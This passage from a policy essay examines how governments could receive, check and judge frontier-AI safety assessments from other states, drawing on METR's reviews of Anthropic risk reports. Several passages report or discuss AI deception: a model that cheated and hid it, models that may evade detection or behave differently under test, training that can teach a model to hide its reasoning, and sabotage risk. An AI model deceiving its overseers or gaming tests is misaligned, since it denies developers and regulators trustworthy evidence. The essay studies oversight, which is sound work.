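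GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid things fairly openly, and OpenAI caught this and told METR. METR took that as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a recipient that sees a developer's figures improve from one model to the next can't tell whether the newer model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour better. METR says that tests before release can't settle this without deep access to the company's internal systems.

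### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy works well against all three failures.

| Remedy | Sender misleads | Sender is mistaken | Model behaves differently in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a sample of tests | Strong, if the recipient chooses the sample | Weak, because a flawed test gives the same answer twice | Weak |
| Independent evaluators | Moderate, depending on their access and their right to publish | Strong, if they challenge the argument | Moderate |
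| Inspection inside the company | Strong, especially against omissions | Moderate | Moderate, through records of ordinary use |
| Whistleblowers | Strong but unpredictable | Moderate, if staff had raised doubts | Weak |
| Incident reports | Moderate | Strong, but late | Strong, but late |

A recipient can check the reported results by repeating some of the tests. If 5 of 100 results are false and the recipient repeats 20 tests at random, it has about a 68% chance of including at least one false result. With 40 repeats, the chance is about 93%. But if only one result is false, 20 repeats have only a 20% chance of including it. The recipient should therefore always repeat the few tests that the safety case most depends on and choose the rest at random. The home state should commit to its results before the recipient chooses, which it could do with a cryptographic commitment. A different score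 doesn't prove that the home state lied, since the Network's 2024 pilot showed that small changes in test settings can change scores considerably. Repeating tests also requires access to the model, which the home state can refuse.

Independent evaluators could supply this evidence to many recipients at once. The industry's own Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence. But *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside groups appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

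Developers may also control what evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what important evidence was missing. Recipients learn more from this than if METR had published nothing, but they can't check METR's judgement without the missing evidence.

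Recipients might also hire different people for different parts of the assessment. The LessWrong post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* points out that producing a fact, for example by trying to break through a company's security, takes different skills from judging a whole risk argument. The post predicts that companies will keep producing most of the facts. If so, inspectors would need to check how the companies produced them.

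Inspectors inside the company can look for things that no document mentions, such as tests that the developer ran but didn't report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that on-site evaluation is common in nuclear power, while most outside evaluators of AI have had no access to developers' live internal systems. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Recipients would gain most if they could nominate one of those organisations. But a home state is likely to resist foreign inspectors, who might learn other secrets.

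Whistleblowers can reveal a deception that every other check has missed, at no cost to recipients. The UN board lists legal protection for them among its four ways to verify claims about AI. But recipients can't arrange for a whistleblower to come forward, and the protection may not cover reports to foreign governments. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company. It doesn't mention foreign governments, so an employee who warned one directly would take a serious personal risk. An exchange agreement could address this by naming an international office to which employees may safely report.

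Incident reports are evidence from outside the test. They can come from testers as well as developers, as when AISI noticed on 28 July that data was leaving one of its own test systems. How much a recipient learns from them depends on how rare the harm is. In the invented biology example, the home state expected 0.0075 extra attacks a year and the most pessimistic recipient expected 0.25. If an extra attack happened in the first year, the home state's estimate would look very doubtful, since the chance of that would be less than 1% if the estimate were right. But a first year without an extra attack would prove little, because there would be a 78% chance of that even if the pessimist were right. Recipients should therefore also ask for reports of more frequent events, such as jailbreaks and near misses, which would show much sooner whether the safeguards work as described in the safety case.

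An evaluation can find a problem that nobody then fixes. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and specialist organisations. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings in policy, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

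These figures probably understate what companies do. The study counted a response only if the company documented it publicly and linked it to the finding, so a developer that repaired a filter without announcing it would count as having done nothing. But a foreign government has the same public record and can't tell an unannounced repair from no repair. The home state could solve this by attaching a list of every adverse finding by an outside evaluator, with what the developer did about each one and whether anyone tested the repair.

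## Which governments could judge the material, and with what help?

A government that receives an honest and fairly complete assessment from the home state still needs people who can understand it. Any capable official can read a list of harms and pass the advice on to hospitals. Replacing an assumption in a risk estimate requires someone who understands probability and knows the local facts. Finding a hole in a safety case usually requires people who have tested frontier models themselves, and reviewing a restricted biology annex requires biologists with security clearance. Few governments employ all of these people.

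### How much capacity governments have

Founding budgets give a rough idea of the differences between governments. Britain put £100 million into the forerunner of its institute in 2023. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years in 2024, or about C$10 million a year. The US Congress allotted up to $10 million to the American institute for 2024. These sums are old and cover different periods, and governments seldom publish comparable figures for current staff, computing or experts with security clearance.

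A large state can also call on people outside its institute. In November 2024 the United States set up a task force that connected its small institute with the NSA and the government's nuclear laboratories. AISI points out that state evaluators can use national security information in their tests. A small country may have a good institute but no weapons laboratory or large intelligence agency to advise it.

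Staff time can matter more than computing. A run on Zero Energy needed few resources compared with the months of work that went into building the network. AISI, the British institute, says its first sets of tests took thousands of hours of work, and in October 2026 it reported that it was still improving the security of its test systems. A new institute would need similar security before it ran a dangerous model, but not to read a safety case. An institute of Canada's size could therefore aim to start reviewing documents long before it could repeat the hardest tests.

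Many countries have no such institute. Stauffacher writes that most developing countries lack a dedicated AI regulator, and cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. A government can have an AI strategy and a responsible minister but nobody who can judge an argument about safeguards.

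### What outside review has taken

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and its accounts show what competent reviewers need. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act against its developer in ways that lead to a catastrophe. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of the assessment's assumptions, and Anthropic answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions from anyone who reads that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

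An honest developer can therefore be wrong about its own training, and a reviewer may discover the error only if they know what to ask. The exchange also improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones, while the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examines the same kind of risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It also rated fifteen claims separately. It agreed with nine, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one, but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind eight of the fifteen. Its main objections were that the model might have recognised the tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities.

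Much of that evidence came from a survey of sixteen Anthropic employees, which the company relied on even more in its argument about automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains a flaw in the survey's crucial question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

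Of the sixteen employees Anthropic questioned, eleven gave reassuring answers and five at first gave more worrying ones. Anthropic questioned only the five again. Four changed their answers, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no".

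METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It was reassured by its own tests and by months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. A government that received an assessment before the model's release would not have that record of public use, so it would need stronger evidence in the document than METR did.

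METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also had extensive internal data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

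| Review | Time | Non-public material | What METR could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | About ten weeks | Full report, internal review, sample test data, checklist answers and one staff interview | Whether Anthropic's estimates of the growth in effective computing power were accurate |
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Three weeks | Full report, draft internal review and written answers | Whether the model could hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests |
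| METR on automated research by Opus 4.6 | Just over seven weeks | Survey questions, details of the follow-up and some internal monitoring results | Whether automation of AI research would give early warning of danger in biology or cyber security |
| METR on automated research, August report | Eleven weeks, within a larger assessment | Private report, internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Whether the models had crossed the early-warning threshold |

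METR, a specialist organisation, did not look deeply into the link with biology and cyber security because it lacked expertise in those fields. A government that wanted one team to judge a whole assessment would need a wider range of skills than METR has.

The project behind the last review in the table took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that is 27.5 person-weeks, mostly spent on a single question about a single company. If six developers each released two major models a year, and each assessment raised three questions of this size, the 36 reviews would take 990 person-weeks, or about 22 people working 45 weeks a year. Britain could probably staff this. A country with five qualified people could assess only two or three of the twelve models.

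A quicker review relies more on the developer. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment based mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. METR's own tests can be imprecise, too. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put an earlier model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

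METR's access has since grown. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators need both expertise and independence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. A foreign government with neither access nor expertise could not do METR's work from the documents alone.

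### How far experts agree

Experts may reach different answers from the same evidence. In the larger assessment, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny. More access gave METR better evidence, but METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both organisations' researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

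Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put numbers on their confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyber attacks. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped to improve the argument. They also had AI models take the place of experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. Other people can repeat this process more easily than a human discussion, but the models could all make the same mistake.

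*An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) showed that formulas for combining confidence in the parts of a safety case can give implausible results, and found little evidence that the formulas work in practice. A recipient should therefore distrust a statement such as "we are 97% confident in this safety case" unless the sender shows where the number came from.

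There is little direct evidence on how often two expert teams would reach the same verdict on the same frontier safety case, but a 2022 forecasting tournament offers a loose comparison. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster" (somebody with an excellent record on other questions) put it at 0.38%. The groups argued for months, with rewards for persuading each other, and hardly changed their estimates. Reviewers of a safety case might agree more because the question is narrower, but a recipient shouldn't expect a second opinion to settle every dispute. Two reviews that rate each claim separately, as METR does, would be more useful because the recipient could see which claims cause the disagreement.

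### What the recipient must supply

The home state seldom knows local conditions abroad, so the recipient has to work out its own exposure. Suppose an assessment estimates that a hospital without night-time network monitoring has a 2% chance each year of losing its computers for more than a week in an AI-assisted attack. A country where ten of a hundred hospitals lack monitoring should expect 0.2 such outages a year, or one every five years. A country where eighty of a hundred lack it should expect 1.6 a year, eight times as many, even though both received the same assessment.

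The risk also depends on the connections between hospitals. If all eighty use the same computer supplier, an attacker who breaks in through that supplier could shut them all down together. The average would still be 1.6 closures a year, but it would come from a 2% chance each year of losing all eighty hospitals in the same week. Only the recipient's health ministry is likely to know which suppliers each hospital uses.

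A similar list should cover the foreign data centres that run a country's services. Stauffacher describes how military strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A cyber attack on a shared data centre could also disrupt services across borders. A country needs to know which of its services run in a data centre to tell whether a threat to that centre also threatens its banks.

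Stauffacher notes that AI training data barely represent thousands of languages spoken in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. This could make a model less useful to an attacker who writes in one of them, but it could also make the filters worse at recognising a harmful request. A country can find out which effect is larger only if fluent speakers test both the model and its filters. For an unreleased model, the home state's institute could run the speakers' questions.

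The recipient may have good reason to keep its findings to itself, because a list of hospitals with weak networks would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence agencies, including the home state's. It is therefore safer for the recipient to do the local calculation, using a method and inputs sent by the home state, than to send the list abroad. The recipient would need officials who know the hospitals and someone who can do fairly simple arithmetic, which many countries without an AI institute could provide.

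### Forms of help

Pooling reviewers would make the work manageable, since eleven countries could provide the 22 people in the earlier calculation by contributing two each. The EU reviews pesticides in a similar way. One member state's regulator drafts the assessment of an active ingredient, and the other member states and the European Food Safety Authority comment on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which shows that one team can examine several developers in a single exercise. But countries in a pool would depend on the lead reviewer's judgement and priorities, so all eleven might miss a flaw that the reviewer missed. A second country should therefore check the few claims that matter most, and each member should be free to publish a dissent.

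A standing expert panel would build up experience from one assessment to the next, and it could serve countries that have no experts to contribute to a pool. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and Stauffacher wants it to review the threshold for his proposed agreement. That panel currently summarises research for governments, so it would need a new mandate, more staff and security clearances to review restricted safety cases. Countries would come to depend on whoever appoints the members. Many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies, used to work for them or hold their shares, so strict independence rules would leave fewer candidates.

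The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) is a precedent for peer review between governments. Each member state reports, normally every three years, on how it keeps its nuclear power plants safe. Other members read the report and send written questions, then discuss the reports in groups that mix countries with many reactors and countries with few or none. Austria, which has no nuclear power, can question France. The convention relies on peer pressure instead of penalties, and the discussions are confidential so that officials can speak frankly.

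For AI, each home state would report on how it checks its developers' safety cases, and officials from other countries would question it. A small country would get answers it could not obtain alone and would learn from the questions that better-equipped countries ask. But it would depend on the home state being candid and on those countries being willing to ask an ally awkward questions. A three-year cycle is also far too slow for individual models, since several generations may be released between meetings. Peer review would therefore suit the home state's system of oversight, while each release would need a faster procedure.

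Plain-language summaries help ministers, hospital managers and others who must act but won't read a technical annex. They are cheap to produce, but readers depend on the writer's choice of what to leave out. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but hid how close it was to two. An independent reviewer who has read the full assessment should write the summary and state how uncertain each main conclusion is.

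AI tools could translate an assessment and help a small team find contradictions, check calculations and list assumptions that lack evidence. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an AI agent's work and check their own interpretation against the transcript. Two officials using such tools might cover in a week what would otherwise take them months, though they would still have to judge whether the problems the tools flagged were real.

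The best AI tool for reviewing a safety case may come from the developer under review, which creates an awkward dependence. Officials also give up some control over a restricted annex when they upload it to a foreign company's service. An open-weight model from another developer, run on the government's own computers, avoids both problems but may be less capable. Senders who know which tool recipients use could exploit it by rewriting a safety case until it passes the tool's review. METR recommends that Anthropic use several different AI models for its internal checks and have people verify the results. The same advice would suit recipients.

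### Is it worth sending documents that few can read?

Critics of document exchange would say that it offers only the appearance of consultation. A ministry with no AI specialists might receive 200 pages, be unable to comment usefully before the deadline, and later be told that it raised no objection. The home state could then claim that it consulted a hundred countries when only three or four were able to reply. METR's experience supports part of this complaint. Its reviewers are specialists but still needed private material and weeks of correspondence to find some of the most important faults.

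Defenders would answer that an author has to be careful if even a few readers can expose a mistake. The staff survey is a good test of this claim because the public could see one fault but not another. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed that five of the sixteen employees had at first given more worrying answers. Anyone who compared it with the risk report could have seen that the report made the result look more unanimous than it was. But METR learned only from private correspondence that one of the five had never answered the question. A written case therefore gave skilled readers something to check, but they also needed the right to ask questions.

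Defenders also argue that countries learn to judge assessments by receiving them. Singapore's institute has some experience of this. Its first score in the 2024 pilot was faulty, but it later led part of the third joint exercise. But Singapore is rich, already had an institute and worked directly with other testers. A poorer country may train two good reviewers and then lose them to better-paid jobs abroad, a problem Stauffacher describes for AI specialists in general. Sending documents to a ministry won't build capacity if nobody there has the time or training to use them.

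The defenders have the better case for sending the documents, since withholding them would leave countries without specialists no better informed and would prevent countries that have them from finding mistakes. But the critics are right that a home state should not count a missing reply as consent. It should have to answer written questions before release, including questions from a pool or panel acting for countries without specialists. It should also send its answers to every recipient, so that a country with no experts to spare can benefit when another country's experts find a flaw.
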